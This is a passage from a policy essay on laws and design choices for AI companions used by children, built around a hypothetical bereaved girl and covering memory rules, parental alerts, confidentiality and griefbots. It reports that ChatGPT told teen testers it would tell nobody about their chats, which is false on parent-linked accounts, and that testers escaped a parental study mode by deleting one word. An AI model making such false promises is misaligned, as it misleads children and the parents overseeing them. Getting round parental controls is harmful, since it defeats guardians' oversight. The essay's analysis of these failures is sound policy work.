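The rule also prevents uses that many parents would welcome. If the companion suggested on Monday that she ask her father about the trip, it couldn't ask on Tuesday how that went. It also couldn't point out that she has asked for her mother's voice five nights in a row. Read literally, the rule would even stop it from considering on Tuesday that she had said on Monday she wanted to be with her mother. California's definition of memory excludes information needed for a child's safety, but New York's rule has no such exception. New York's earlier companion law, which requires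 a protocol for suicidal users, remains in force, and the attorney general could use regulations to explain how the two apply together.

Nadia's school could avoid the problem with the fractions exercise by having a teacher mention the bereavement in the tutor's instructions, because the rule covers only what the system learned from the user.

The ban on raising a child's feelings will be harder to apply. If Nadia types "hi", the companion can't ask whether she is sad tonight, but if she types "I miss Mum", it can say that this sounds hard. It is less clear whether it can then ask what she misses most, because the question invites her to say more than she chose to. Levy quotes Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

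The restriction makes sense because a company can use questions about feelings to keep a tired child talking at bedtime. But a child who types only about fractions after a funeral may be waiting for someone to ask how they feel. The law leaves that question to people, which works if someone at home or school asks.

Companies had about nine weeks between the signing and the start date. LaCasse calls this a short turnaround in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. A child who has used a companion all year may find on New Year's Day that it has forgotten her stories and no longer talks like a friend. The law doesn't require anyone to warn her. Companies should tell parents about the change in December and offer families a copy of the child's stories. Offering the copy would probably be lawful, because the memory rule concerns what the companion does while talking to her.

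The rules also depend on where the child is. A girl from California whose father has turned on her companion's memory could spend a week with her grandmother in Buffalo and find that the companion no longer remembers anything personal.

### China's consent rule

China's interim measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They require a guardian's consent for children under 14, a special mode for minors, and parental controls. They also bar companies from offering minors virtual relatives and create duties to notify guardians.

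For Nadia, China's rules resemble California's, except that the company needs her father's agreement before she starts, while in California she can use a limited companion without it. Requiring consent protects a child whose father would have refused, but it also prevents a child with no guardian willing or able to answer from using a companion at all. The consent rule stops at 14, but Californian parents keep their guaranteed power to disable access until 16.

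The measures exclude learning services, so an AI maths tutor would normally fall outside them. This is reasonable while the tutor only teaches maths. But if a child starts telling it about her dead mother every evening, she may need the same protection as any other user of an AI companion, and regulators will have to decide whether the exclusion still applies.

### The federal bill and the case for a ban

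The GUARD Act would take the choice away from guardians as well as children. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on 30 April 2026. Machine Herald (2026), citing Roll Call, reports the vote as 22 to 0.

Senator Hawley's office says in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that the bill would ban companies from providing minors with companions that simulate relationships or emotional interactions. The amended definition in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) covers a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, either by showing affection or discussing the user's emotional disclosures, or by presenting a lasting persona as a sentient being, fictional character or social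 entity. Nadia's companion would almost certainly qualify, but a tutor that can answer only maths questions would not.

On the day the Act took effect, operators would have to freeze every existing companion account and reopen it only after verifying that the user was an adult. Nadia would lose her companion suddenly, which a careful father would try to avoid, and her stories would be locked inside the account.

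The GUARD Act has made little visible progress since the committee vote. Bill Sponsor, a legislation tracker, shows that it joined the Senate's calendar on 11 May, and there appear to be no reports of a floor vote since. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that in November senators hoped to use the annual defence bill to pass a different proposal by Hawley, on lawsuits by victims of online sexual exploitation. If Congress doesn't pass the GUARD Act before its session ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. The bill has no effective date yet, although the original version would have applied 180 days after enactment.

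Supporters of a ban can point to the limits of parental controls. These controls depend on a parent to learn how a product works, notice a problem and act, and Nadia's father has to do this four months after his wife's death. Some controls also fail, as testers showed when they escaped ChatGPT's Study Hours by deleting one word. A ban would protect children whose parents never open the settings. It would also spare Nadia's father from having to take the companion away himself. Hawley's office says that parents whose children had died or harmed themselves at the direction of chatbots watched the committee advance the bill.

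The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objects in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* that under the bill a parent could neither consent to a child's use nor register an account for her. It also objects that the ban treats 13-year-olds and 16-year-olds alike, however mature they are, and that age checks threaten adults' privacy and free speech. ITIF would prefer better parental controls and more openness about what companions discuss with children.

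ITIF is less convincing about the benefits. It argues that companions can help minors as therapists, tutors or coaches, but no trial has shown that they help bereaved children. It also claims that most young people don't confuse companions with friends, but in Kahn's experiment most children thought that a robot they had known for 15 minutes could be a friend.

The objection about parents is much stronger. The state may sometimes overrule a guardian and child together, as it did when Sarah Prince let her niece offer magazines on the street. But the evidence that companions harm children like Nadia is too weak to justify taking the decision from every parent in the country. Banning particular behaviour, such as pleading with a child to stay, needs less evidence because families lose almost nothing by it. New York's memory rule needs more evidence than a ban on pleading, but less than taking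 the whole decision from parents, because it removes something a thoughtful parent might want to keep.

Giving parents a larger role has critics too. The CHATBOT Act, another Senate bill, would set federal rules for parents' role in teenagers' access to AI. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticizes the bill as a one-size-fits-all mandate. A parent who trusts her 16-year-old to use AI unsupervised might not want the role Congress would assign her.

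### Broader rules in the EU and the UK

Neither the European Union nor the United Kingdom appears to have a law specifically for AI companions, but broader laws apply to them. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's age-related vulnerabilities in ways that distort their behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Parents can't waive it. The ban would cover a companion that used a child's grief to keep her talking until she was ill, but probably not one that only remembered her stories.

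The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gives guardians a narrower power. When a company relies on consent to process a child's data, a parent must give or authorise that consent until the child turns 16. Countries can lower that age to 13, as the UK did in its own version. Nadia's father would therefore have to authorise consent-based processing of her data, though a company can sometimes rely on another legal basis.

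### Threats to the state laws

There appear to be no reports of a court challenge to S9051B so far, but NetChoice, a technology industry group, has asked a federal judge to block related New York rules on personalised social media feeds and overnight alerts for children. Those rules are due to begin on 25 January 2027 and give parents a say in whether platforms can use these features, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules before January* (2026). A parent in New York may therefore be able to approve a personalised video feed for a child but not an AI companion that remembers the child's mother.

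S9051B relies partly on the social media law's methods for checking age, but it includes a substitute in case the regulations on those methods aren't in effect. A win for NetChoice therefore wouldn't necessarily disable the chatbot law, though it could encourage a challenge on free speech grounds. ITIF expects courts to reject the GUARD Act for restricting speech, but early in Megan Garcia's lawsuit, the judge refused to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech.

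Congress could also remove the state protections. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft Senate bill would override state AI laws. That would address a complaint in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, where Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills and warns of a patchwork. But if the bill overrode child safety laws without replacing them, Nadia's father would lose both California's controls and New York's limits.

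### How little the child decides

Adam's Law gives teenagers one small choice from the age of 16. They can continue a stored conversation, provided the operator doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them. Nadia, who is ten, doesn't get this choice. The operator must also test its safety features with children and parents by 2028, which may make the buttons easier to find but won't give Nadia any control over them.

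A child's strongest right in California is to sue, or have a parent sue for her, if she suffers actual harm because an operator broke the main safety rules. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious emotional distress. New York's law doesn't give children or guardians a right to sue. The attorney general enforces it and can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

Neither state requires anyone to warn Nadia, or ask what she wants, before her father disables access. The Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children a right to be heard, but even where it applies, the companion rules do little to put that right into practice. Europe's data rules give teenagers more control over their data, but not over their relationship with a companion.

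Legislators have a reasonable excuse for not making companies judge a child's maturity. A company can't tell how mature a ten-year-old is, and a law that made it try would risk the mistakes that led judges to trust doctors rather than shopkeepers with this task. Her father should weigh her wishes.

But the law could help her father hear her wishes. An operator could offer a button that lets a child ask her parent to change a setting and explain why. When there was no danger, the operator could also give her a few days' notice before access ended and offer the family her stories. Her father could still refuse, but he would first read why she wants the companion to remember the day they went looking for the sea.

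## Keeping a child's secrets and alerting a guardian

A button that sends Nadia's request to her father passes on only what she chose to tell him. He has asked for the companion to report what she says, but she wants it to keep her secrets. Four ideas are easy to confuse here.

Privacy is a person's control over who learns about her. Nadia has privacy if she can type about her mother without anyone reading over her shoulder. Confidentiality is a duty someone else takes on to share what she tells them only under conditions she knows about. Secrecy means deliberately hiding something from a particular person, as Nadia would if she took the app off her home screen every morning. Deception means causing someone to believe something false.

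Suppose Nadia's father asks the companion whether she talked about her mother last night. The companion could keep her confidence by answering, "I don't repeat what she tells me, but you could ask her." It shouldn't say, "No, we did fractions," because that would be a lie, and Nadia's wish for privacy doesn't justify it. The companion can also keep a story private without encouraging Nadia to hide that she uses the companion.

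### What counsellors do, and what a machine can copy

Child therapists and school counsellors usually explain the limits of confidentiality before a child confides anything. They tell her that most of what she says will stay between them, but that they will have to tell someone if she is in danger or if anybody is hurting her. Many therapists say this with a parent in the room, so that the parent doesn't expect a full report. If the child later turns out to be in danger, the counsellor tells another adult only what that adult needs to know to protect her. Where it is safe, the counsellor lets the child know beforehand and may let her choose how her parent is told.

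A ten-year-old has less confidentiality in therapy than an adult. Parents usually have to agree to the therapy, and in many places they can see at least some of the records. Counsellors still ask parents to hold back from reading them, because a child who expects her father to read everything will write with him in mind.

A companion can easily give the same opening explanation. According to GovBuddy's copy of Adam's Law, operators must tell children with linked accounts, in age-appropriate language, that a parent may hear about signs of danger. Operators can also keep an alert short and tell the child about it.

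Like the doctors in the Gillick case, the counsellor answers to a professional body, and she can ask a supervisor for advice and see the child again. American states also require many professionals who work with children to report suspected abuse. An AI companion has no such duties, and its operator keeps a copy of every conversation. Staff may read the records, a court may demand them, and Character.AI planned to auction its users' chats. Earlier research cited in *What Parents Can See* found that teenagers expected chatbots to keep secrets because chatbots are outside the human social world. A chatbot has no friends to gossip with, but its operator may keep the conversation longer than a friend would remember it.

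So the companion should never simply say yes when Nadia asks it to keep a secret. It could say, "I won't repeat this to your dad unless I think you're in danger. But the company keeps a copy, and he may be able to ask for it." In tests, ChatGPT gave a much worse answer, one that is false on an account linked to a parent. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said that it told testers posing as teenagers it wouldn't tell anybody about their conversations, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

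### What parents notice and what teenagers describe

*What Parents Can See* suggests that parents often don't know how their children use AI companions, which makes confidentiality matter more. The researchers collected 3.2 million Reddit posts from January 2023 to July 2026, drawn from six parenting forums and two teenage ones. They used keywords and then a language model to narrow these to 1,628 posts about young people's use of AI companions, 1,489 from the teenage forums and 139 from the parenting ones. They developed 20 categories by reading posts themselves, then had a second model apply them to the whole set.

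| What the post mentions | Teenagers' forums | Parents' forums |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Using AI for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |
| Romantic or sexual use | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |

The researchers attribute this to parents noticing visible signs. A child who chats until two in the morning looks tired at breakfast, and a sexual message stands out when a parent scrolls through the log, but a conversation about a quarrel with a friend is easy to miss. The parents mostly responded by restricting use (39% of their posts) or supervising it (37%), often by reading the logs. Only 3% mentioned joining in.

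A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that parents tend to post on these forums when something has gone wrong, and few would post because a chat made their child feel better. The 5% who mentioned emotional support as a benefit amount to only seven posts, and agreement between the model and the human coders was only moderate for that category. The two groups also differ in age, since many of the parents were writing about young children.

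Nadia's father would probably do better than these parents if he read the log, because he would recognise his wife in the first line, but he wouldn't learn why Nadia tells those stories to a machine or whether she sleeps better afterwards. The researchers conclude that parents should ask their children about such things, and warn against using the findings to justify more invasive monitoring.

### When a company has to raise the alarm

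Danger is different, because a child who is planning to kill herself may not tell anyone if they ask. Adam's Law sets out what an operator must do from July 2027:

1. The companion must refer the child promptly to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline.
2. If the operator judges a threat of suicide or self-harm to be both credible and imminent, it must alert a linked parent as quickly as is practicable, connect the child directly to a crisis line, or do both.
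3. It may not choose the parent if notifying him risks a threat of serious harm to the child.
4. If it does notify him, it must tell the child.

An operator could therefore connect Nadia to a crisis line without alerting her father, who is asleep in the next room. That choice protects a child whose father is dangerous, but it seems wrong for a ten-year-old whose loving father can sit with her until morning.

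Under a second duty, an operator that knows from the conversations that a child has died or seriously harmed herself must notify a parent if practicable. This part of the law doesn't repeat the exception for a dangerous parent. It also doesn't stop parents from using their existing rights to request a child's data, so a father who never received an alert might still obtain the conversation that the operator had kept from him.

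China's measures leave the company less choice. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that a provider must calm a user in extreme distress and encourage her to seek help. If her life is in danger, the provider must intervene and promptly contact her guardian or emergency contact. City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), has no exception for a guardian who is himself the danger. The word "or" may allow a company to call an aunt instead, if the family had named her as the emergency contact. If the only name on the account is the father's, the measures seem to require the company to call him.

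OpenAI already alerts parents voluntarily. Its software scans for signs of serious self-harm and, since August, eating disorders. A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the conversation, according to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*. The linked parent receives an email, text or push notification with only the information needed to keep the teenager safe. The teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but the parent will be notified.

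Each teenager can link to only one parent, so a warning about a bereaved girl could go to her dead mother's phone.

### Whether the alerts arrive

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes how the Youth AI Safety Institute tested these alerts. The testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each one to a parent account, and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour. They received no alerts for these accounts, but four in total for two accounts they had used for weeks. Two of the four arrived within an hour of the first crisis message, one after three hours, and one after three days.

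OpenAI replied that alerts take about three hours to start working on newly linked accounts, partly because the company checks that it is connecting the teenager to the right adult. That is a good reason for a delay, but some of the test accounts had been linked for longer than that.

On one of the older accounts, the testers sent 251 prompts that psychiatrists thought deserved a crisis resource, and got two alerts. ChatGPT didn't necessarily miss 249 emergencies, since one alert can cover many messages, and a message can call for a hotline number before it calls for alerting a parent. The lack of alerts on the new accounts is more worrying. The institute suspects that alerts depend on a history of troubling conversations. Experts do look for patterns over time, according to research cited in *What Parents Can See*, but a child's request for a plan to end her life should trigger an alert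 even without that history.

One of the invented teenagers was Amara, a 14-year-old whose mother had died and who lived with an abusive father. Alerting him might have been the most dangerous response to her conversations. ChatGPT sent no alert, but that doesn't show it understood the danger, because it also sent none for the teenagers without abusive fathers.

Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) announced alerts for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. Staff review every flagged chat first, and Meta will alert the parent if the teenager's meaning is ambiguous. Schenck and AssembleDebug (2026) report in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* that Gemini had no such alerts in early November, but that Google appeared to be building them.

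### False alarms among grieving children

Both OpenAI and Meta would rather risk a false alarm than stay silent. How reasonable that is depends partly on how common false alarms are, and neither company gave an error rate when it announced its alerts. An invented example shows why most alerts from even a good detector can be false.

Suppose 100,000 bereaved children use a companion, and 1,000 of them (1%) are in imminent danger. A detector flags 90% of those children and 2% of the other 99,000. It sends 900 correct alerts and 1,980 false ones, so about 31% of its alerts are correct.

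Grieving children also say things that sound like suicidal thoughts. A ten-year-old who says "I want to be with Mum" may be planning to die, or may just miss her mother at bedtime. If such sentences raise the detector's false-positive rate to 10%, only about 8% of its flags are correct.

| | 2% wrongly flagged | 10% wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Children in danger, flagged | 900 | 900 |
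| Children in danger, missed | 100 | 100 |
| Other children flagged | 1,980 | 9,900 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 31% | 8% |

The rarer the danger, the larger the share of flags that are false. If only one child in a thousand were in imminent danger, even the detector that wrongly flags 2% of children who are not in danger would be correct in about 4% of its flags.

Human reviewers can help. Suppose they dismiss four in five of the 9,900 false flags and pass on 95% of the real ones. Parents would then receive 855 correct alerts and 1,980 false ones, bringing the share that are correct back to 30%. But the reviewers would have dismissed 45 children who were in danger, and strangers would have read the private conversations of 10,800 grieving children. The companion could avoid some of this by asking the child what she means, as a counsellor would: "Do you mean you're thinking about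 dying, or that you miss her?" Her answer won't always be true.

Most parents would probably accept two false alarms for every correct alert, because a child whose risk goes unnoticed may die. Eleven would be harder to accept, mainly because false alarms affect later conversations. Suppose Nadia's father reads at 11 p.m. that his daughter may want to die, when she only misses her mother. He might delete the companion by morning, and she would learn never to write the sentence that prompted the alert again. Or he might keep it, but stop opening its messages after a third false alarm.

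The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the alert does. Sending police to the house over an ambiguous sentence could terrify a child. A message to Nadia's father could say that she wrote something tonight that might mean she is thinking of dying or might mean she misses her mother, and ask him to sit with her. It should also give the time she wrote it, which was missing from the alerts the testers received. If the alarm is false, her father will have had a bad fright, but also a conversation with her that they probably needed. An operator can therefore accept many more false alarms for messages like this than for calls to the emergency services, which it should keep for clear and immediate danger.

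### Transcripts, summaries or danger alerts only

Nadia's father could receive everything she types, a summary of it, or nothing unless she is in danger. Meta gives parents a summary of the general topics their teenagers raise with its AI, but "not the exact messages sent", according to *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) explains that parents see a topic even if the AI declined to discuss it.

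| What the guardian receives | Nadia and her father | A child whose guardian hits her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full transcripts | He learns everything, and she may stop writing honestly | He reads her disclosure |
| Summaries | He learns that she talks about her mother and can ask her about it | A heading such as "family conflict" may be enough to warn him |
| Danger alerts only | Her stories stay private, but he may not know that she is grieving at night | Safe only if the alert doesn't go to him |

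The best argument for giving Nadia's father transcripts is that she is ten. He would supervise her in a swimming pool, and a company that has known her for a few months shouldn't keep things from him. He may also spot a problem that no detector would, such as a companion that keeps telling her it missed her. This argument seems right for a five-year-old, who should have a parent sitting beside her anyway.

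At Nadia's age, a short summary and danger alerts seem better. The summary could give the time she spent and a few broad subjects, and she should see it before her guardian does, so that she knows what he knows. "Talked about Mum, 20 minutes" would help him start a conversation with her without revealing that she wrote about him crying in the kitchen. If he has a specific worry, he could ask to read some of the conversations together with her. A sixteen-year-old could reasonably expect only danger alerts.

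The risk of abuse is a strong reason not to send transcripts to guardians by default. Suppose a girl types that her father hit her and that he will be furious if he finds out she told. If he normally receives transcripts, her safety depends on the software recognising the disclosure and withholding it before he reads it. Some disclosures will be too vague for the software to recognise, and a gap in the record might make him suspicious. If he never receives transcripts, a missed disclosure at least doesn't reach him. This reason holds even though most fathers would never hurt anyone, because the operator can't tell in advance which children need the protection.

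A summary needs similar care. An operator could use headings broad enough that a disclosure of abuse and a chat about a cousin's birthday both appear as "family". Before releasing records at a guardian's request, the operator should also have a trained person check them for signs of abuse, and get legal advice if there are any.

Keeping the disclosure from her father doesn't get the girl any help. Adam's Law requires alerts only about suicide and self-harm. It doesn't require operators to report abuse to anyone, but it lets a companion give a child information about abuse. The companion should tell her that she isn't to blame, that it can't protect her itself, and that a teacher, a doctor or a child helpline can. It could help her decide what to say and to whom. It shouldn't advise her to confront her father. It also shouldn't promise that nobody will ever know, because the person she tells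 may have to report the abuse. If she says that he is coming up the stairs, the companion should tell her how to reach the emergency services, and the operator should contact them if it knows where she is.

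## Imitating a dead parent for a child

Nadia's request that the companion speak in her mother's voice would not set off an alert, and her father might agree to it. If the companion agreed, it would become a griefbot. Some companies build griefbots from a dead person's messages and recordings, but a general chatbot can become one from a single paragraph about how the person talked. Nadia's companion already has more than that from the many stories she has told it.

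A child who says "I want to hear Mum" could mean several things.

| What the child may want | Example | Who chose the words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talk about the dead parent | The companion brings up the drive to the sea | Nadia, who told it the story |
| A replay of what the parent left | It plays a voicemail or reads out a birthday card | Her mother |
| New speech in the parent's voice | "I'm so proud of you, darling" | The software |

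The companion becomes a griefbot only when it produces new speech in the parent's name, but it can easily cross that line. "Your mum wants you to know she misses you" refers to the mother in the third person, yet it claims to pass on a message from her. When the companion talks about Nadia's mother, it should therefore keep to what the family has told it. Imitating the mother's voice to read a real letter is also a borderline case, because the words are hers but the family could then use the imitation to say anything. Nadia's father could read the letter aloud instead.

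### A dying mother's griefbot for her son

*Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) describes a hypothetical app called Paren't. Anna has been ill since her son Sam was four. She and her husband John think Sam is too young to understand how serious her illness is, so they shield him from it. Anna uploads messages, photos and recordings to the app, then trains the griefbot by talking to it and adjusting its answers. Sam is eight when she dies. After the funeral, John tells him that his mother has gone to a better place but that he can chat with her online whenever he wants.

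The griefbot seems to comfort Sam at first. But when he talks about his mother in the past tense, it corrects him and says Mom will always be there for him. Later it describes an upcoming in-person meeting. John assumes the app is working well and doesn't notice Sam's confusion.

This story is plausible, but it is fiction, so it isn't evidence that griefbots harm children. Anna's real messages probably included plenty like "See you after school", and a system that imitates them could easily promise to see Sam soon. The griefbot isn't the only problem. Nobody prepared Sam for the death, and "a better place" where his mother can still answer messages would confuse many eight-year-olds.

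Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend restricting griefbots to adults, though they want more research on the exact age limits. They argue for caution because no company can show that a griefbot helps children, or even that it doesn't harm them. They also propose mutual consent, meaning that both the person being imitated and the person who will talk to the griefbot should agree to it. In one of their scenarios, a dying man secretly pays for a twenty-year subscription to a griefbot of himself for his adult children. His son ignores it and gets a stream of reminders. His daughter finds the daily conversations draining, but the company refuses to switch the griefbot off because its contract was with her father.

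To prevent this, they want companies to have respectful procedures for retiring a griefbot at the family's request or after a long period without use. The University of Cambridge quotes Hollanek's suggestion of "a form of digital funeral". That might suit an adult, but an eight-year-old could think his mother had died again.

Anna and John both agreed to the griefbot, but that did not protect Sam. Even if he had agreed too, he could hardly have weighed how it might affect his memories of his mother.

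### Hiding a death from a child

In Science News' *Should we use AI to resurrect digital ‘ghosts’ of the dead?*, Nowaczyk-Basińska says a family could use a griefbot to conceal a parent's death from a child. She gives no real case, but doing this would not be difficult. A father could tell his five-year-old that Mummy is working abroad, and the griefbot could message the child every night.

A father who has an AI companion pose as his daughter's dead mother might do it out of love, or because he can't bring himself to tell her that her mother died. But the lie does more damage the longer she believes it. She misses the funeral, and her relatives and teachers have to keep up the story. When she finds out, she learns all at once that her mother is dead, that the messages were fake and that her father arranged them.

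A companion should refuse this instruction, whatever the guardian says, because following it would mean deceiving a child about her mother's death. A ban on discussing the mother would only limit what the companion talks about.

A companion that refuses to imitate the mother can still leave it to the father to break the news. If he needs until the evening to find the words and his daughter asks that afternoon when Mummy is coming home, the companion can say that this is a question for Daddy and encourage her to go to him. It could also help him plan what to say.

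### What adult users report

No published study appears to have tested griefbots with bereaved children. The closest evidence comes from two small studies in which nearly all the participants were adults.

For *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 bereaved volunteers aged 22 to 50. In a single online session, each volunteer exchanged typed messages with two imitations of someone they had lost, for about 20 minutes each. One spoke as the dead person, and the other spoke about them in the third person. GPT-4 wrote the replies from the volunteer's description, and a researcher checked each reply before sending it.

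The volunteers were largely positive and generally found the first-person version more vivid. They cared more about whether the wording sounded right than about factual accuracy. One man lost interest after a greeting that his stepfather would never have used. A woman said she was "getting the closure I needed so bad", though the paper is inconsistent about whether she had lost her grandmother, her mother or her sister.

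Several volunteers ignored the difference between the two versions and began calling the third-person one "grandma" or "grandpa" immediately after it introduced itself as speaking about their relative. Nadia might do the same with a companion that tells her mother's stories well, even if nobody has set up a griefbot. If she starts calling it Mum, it should gently say that it isn't her mother.

Three of the volunteers had lost a parent or stepparent at least five years before the study. Judging by their ages, all three were probably under 18 when it happened. One of them, who had lost her mother at about 17, preferred the third-person version because it "felt less like impersonating", and found the other "almost too real". One person's reaction proves little, but hers is probably the closest in the study to how Nadia might react.

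A single session can't show the effects of months of use. Li and Lan (2026), in *Remember You*, interviewed 26 people in China, aged 17 to 40, who had used a griefbot for at least a month, two of them for two years. Seven had lost a parent, and the youngest of them was 23. The only minor, a 17-year-old, had talked to an imitation of a celebrity she admired.

Most of the users said the griefbot had brought them relief. One had felt guilty for thinking that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead, and talking to the imitation felt like being forgiven. But some users' memories changed. A woman said she would gradually forget her father's stern side because she didn't want him to become like that. Another showed her AI grandmother an old photograph, and it replied with a story about a windy day and a scarf. She couldn't tell whether she had forgotten that day or the software had invented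 it.

Li and Lan recruited mainly from online platforms where people discuss digital mourning, and they left out anyone who had stopped using a griefbot within a month. That excluded people who tried one once and hated it, so we can't tell from the study how often griefbots help.

The scarf story is especially worrying for a child. A 29-year-old woman has many other memories of her grandmother to compare it with. If a griefbot added an ice cream stop to the drive to the sea, Nadia might have only her father to tell her it never happened. A child whose mother died when she was three might remember nothing that could contradict the griefbot.

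### The argument for prohibition

The argument for keeping griefbots from children is that children can't reliably remember a griefbot is make-believe, that it may stop them from accepting the death, and that the harm would be hard to undo.

Adults seem to treat griefbots as make-believe, according to *Postmortem Avatars in Grief Therapy* (Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a philosophical paper with no participants of its own. They know they aren't talking to the dead person but respond as if they were. Even adults can lose sight of this. Rebecca Nolan's father died when she was 14. She later built a "Dadbot", and while she was making it she learned that her mother was dying. Part of her thought that if it worked, she wouldn't have to lose her mother as well.

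Nadia almost certainly knows that her mother can't come back, but a griefbot would differ from ordinary pretend play. When she plays with a doll, she decides what it says and when the game ends, whereas a griefbot would say things she hadn't chosen, in the voice of the person she trusted most. The premise about make-believe therefore seems right for a five-year-old, plausible for a tired ten-year-old and weak for most sixteen-year-olds.

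The worry about acceptance also applies to adults. Smithsonian magazine's *Would You Chat With an A.I. ‘Ghost’ of a Deceased Loved One?* (2026) quotes Nora Lindemann, a technology ethicist, who fears that users won't need to adjust to a world without the person who died. Research on continuing bonds partly addresses this worry, since many bereaved children talk to a dead parent and this need not be a sign of trouble. But when Nadia imagines her mother's reply, it comes from her own memories and can change as she grows up, whereas a griefbot would supply the reply whenever she asked. Nobody has shown whether this difference affects how children grieve. Almost anything, including a box of photographs, may get in the way of accepting a death, so the possibility that a griefbot would do so doesn't justify a ban by itself.

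The harm could be hard to undo because the family might never work out which memories the software had invented. Removing the griefbot would also make Nadia lose her mother's voice again. The evidence for lasting harm is thin, but Nadia would lose fairly little by waiting, which is the best reason to keep griefbots from children while so little is known. If someone keeps the recordings, she can decide for herself at 18, and until then she can still tell the stories and listen to anything her mother really said.

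#### Supervised therapy and the charge of paternalism

Hatherley and colleagues think griefbots could have a place in therapy. In the established "empty chair" exercise, a patient speaks to the dead person as if they were in the room, then answers from that person's point of view. A therapist could start with a letter to the dead person, move on to the empty chair, and later introduce a griefbot and gradually phase it out. Making the griefbot could also be useful, as drawing a portrait can be, because the patient has to decide how to remember the person.

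A therapist could screen out patients who might come to believe the imitation is real, and help when a griefbot says something terrible. A griefbot imitating one woman's dead partner told her that he was "in hell", which badly distressed her because she was a practising Christian. But Hatherley and colleagues say that griefbots aren't ready for clinical use, and they don't discuss child patients. Their argument supports careful research, perhaps starting with older teenagers, but it doesn't support giving Nadia a griefbot to use in her bedroom.

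They also object that assuming grieving people can't tell fiction from reality infantilises them. They cite a 2025 paper by Podosky whose title calls the problem "affective paternalism", which roughly means restricting people's choices to protect them from their own emotions. This is a good objection to restrictions on adults, but it is much weaker for a ten-year-old, since adults are supposed to make some decisions for her. A sixteen-year-old has a better complaint, and so does a father who has thought carefully but has to follow a rule instead of his own judgement.

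Outside supervised treatment or research, a companion shouldn't produce new speech as a dead parent for anyone under 18. This limit is probably wrong for some teenagers, but a company can't easily tell which ones, and a sixteen-year-old would have to wait only two years.

### Whether China's ban covers a dead parent

China bans virtual relatives and romantic partners for everyone under 18, according to CGTN (2026), the international arm of the Chinese state broadcaster. A guardian can't waive the ban, because the measures' consent rule applies only to other human-like services, according to City-Yuwa's translation. A father in Shanghai could therefore let his daughter use an ordinary AI companion but not a virtual mother.

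It is less clear whether a griefbot counts as a virtual relative, because the measures don't define the term or mention the dead. On a narrow reading, the ban covers only invented characters, such as a big sister for an only child. The drafting history slightly supports this reading. An earlier draft, discussed in CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI*, separately barred services that simulated an elderly user's relatives, so the drafters may have seen imitations of real relatives as a different problem. The final version dropped that clause.

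The broader reading still seems better. A system that talks to a child as her mother gives her a virtual mother, whether a company invented the character or copied a real woman. The measures apply to services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, which describes a griefbot well. Imitations of the dead were also publicly known in China. Daily Tribune's *Checking risks from AI avatars* (2026) describes a growing industry and gives the example of Zhang Xinyu, who had an avatar made of her father after he died of cancer. Regulators could have exempted such avatars from the ban, but they didn't.

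The ban also has no exception for therapy. Services that involve healthcare must also follow the health authorities' rules, so a clinic that offered griefbots to bereaved teenagers would probably break the law even with a therapist present.

Talking about a dead parent remains legal with the required consent, and playing an old voicemail shouldn't count as a virtual relative. Enforcement is the harder problem. In Li and Lan's study, 17 of the 26 users had made their griefbots with Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot. Latham & Watkins note that the measures exclude question-answering services that don't provide continuing emotional interaction, and a company might claim that its chatbot is one of these. That claim would be hard to defend if the chatbot had imitated a child's mother at bedtime every night for a month.

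New York's new law would probably also stop a griefbot from telling Nadia "I miss you too".

### When the child, the guardian and the dead parent disagree

Where no law forbids griefbots for children, a company may have to decide what to do when the family disagrees. It should not provide a griefbot if any one of Nadia, her father or her mother refuses.

Suppose Nadia's father sets up a griefbot because he thinks it will comfort her, but she doesn't want it. She knows whether her mother's voice upsets her, so she shouldn't have to justify her refusal, and the griefbot shouldn't send her messages asking her to reconsider.

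If Nadia wants the griefbot and her father refuses, his decision should stand. The refusal is well within a guardian's discretion, and if he agreed, he would have to hear an imitation of his wife through the bedroom door. He should still ask Nadia what she hoped her mother would say.

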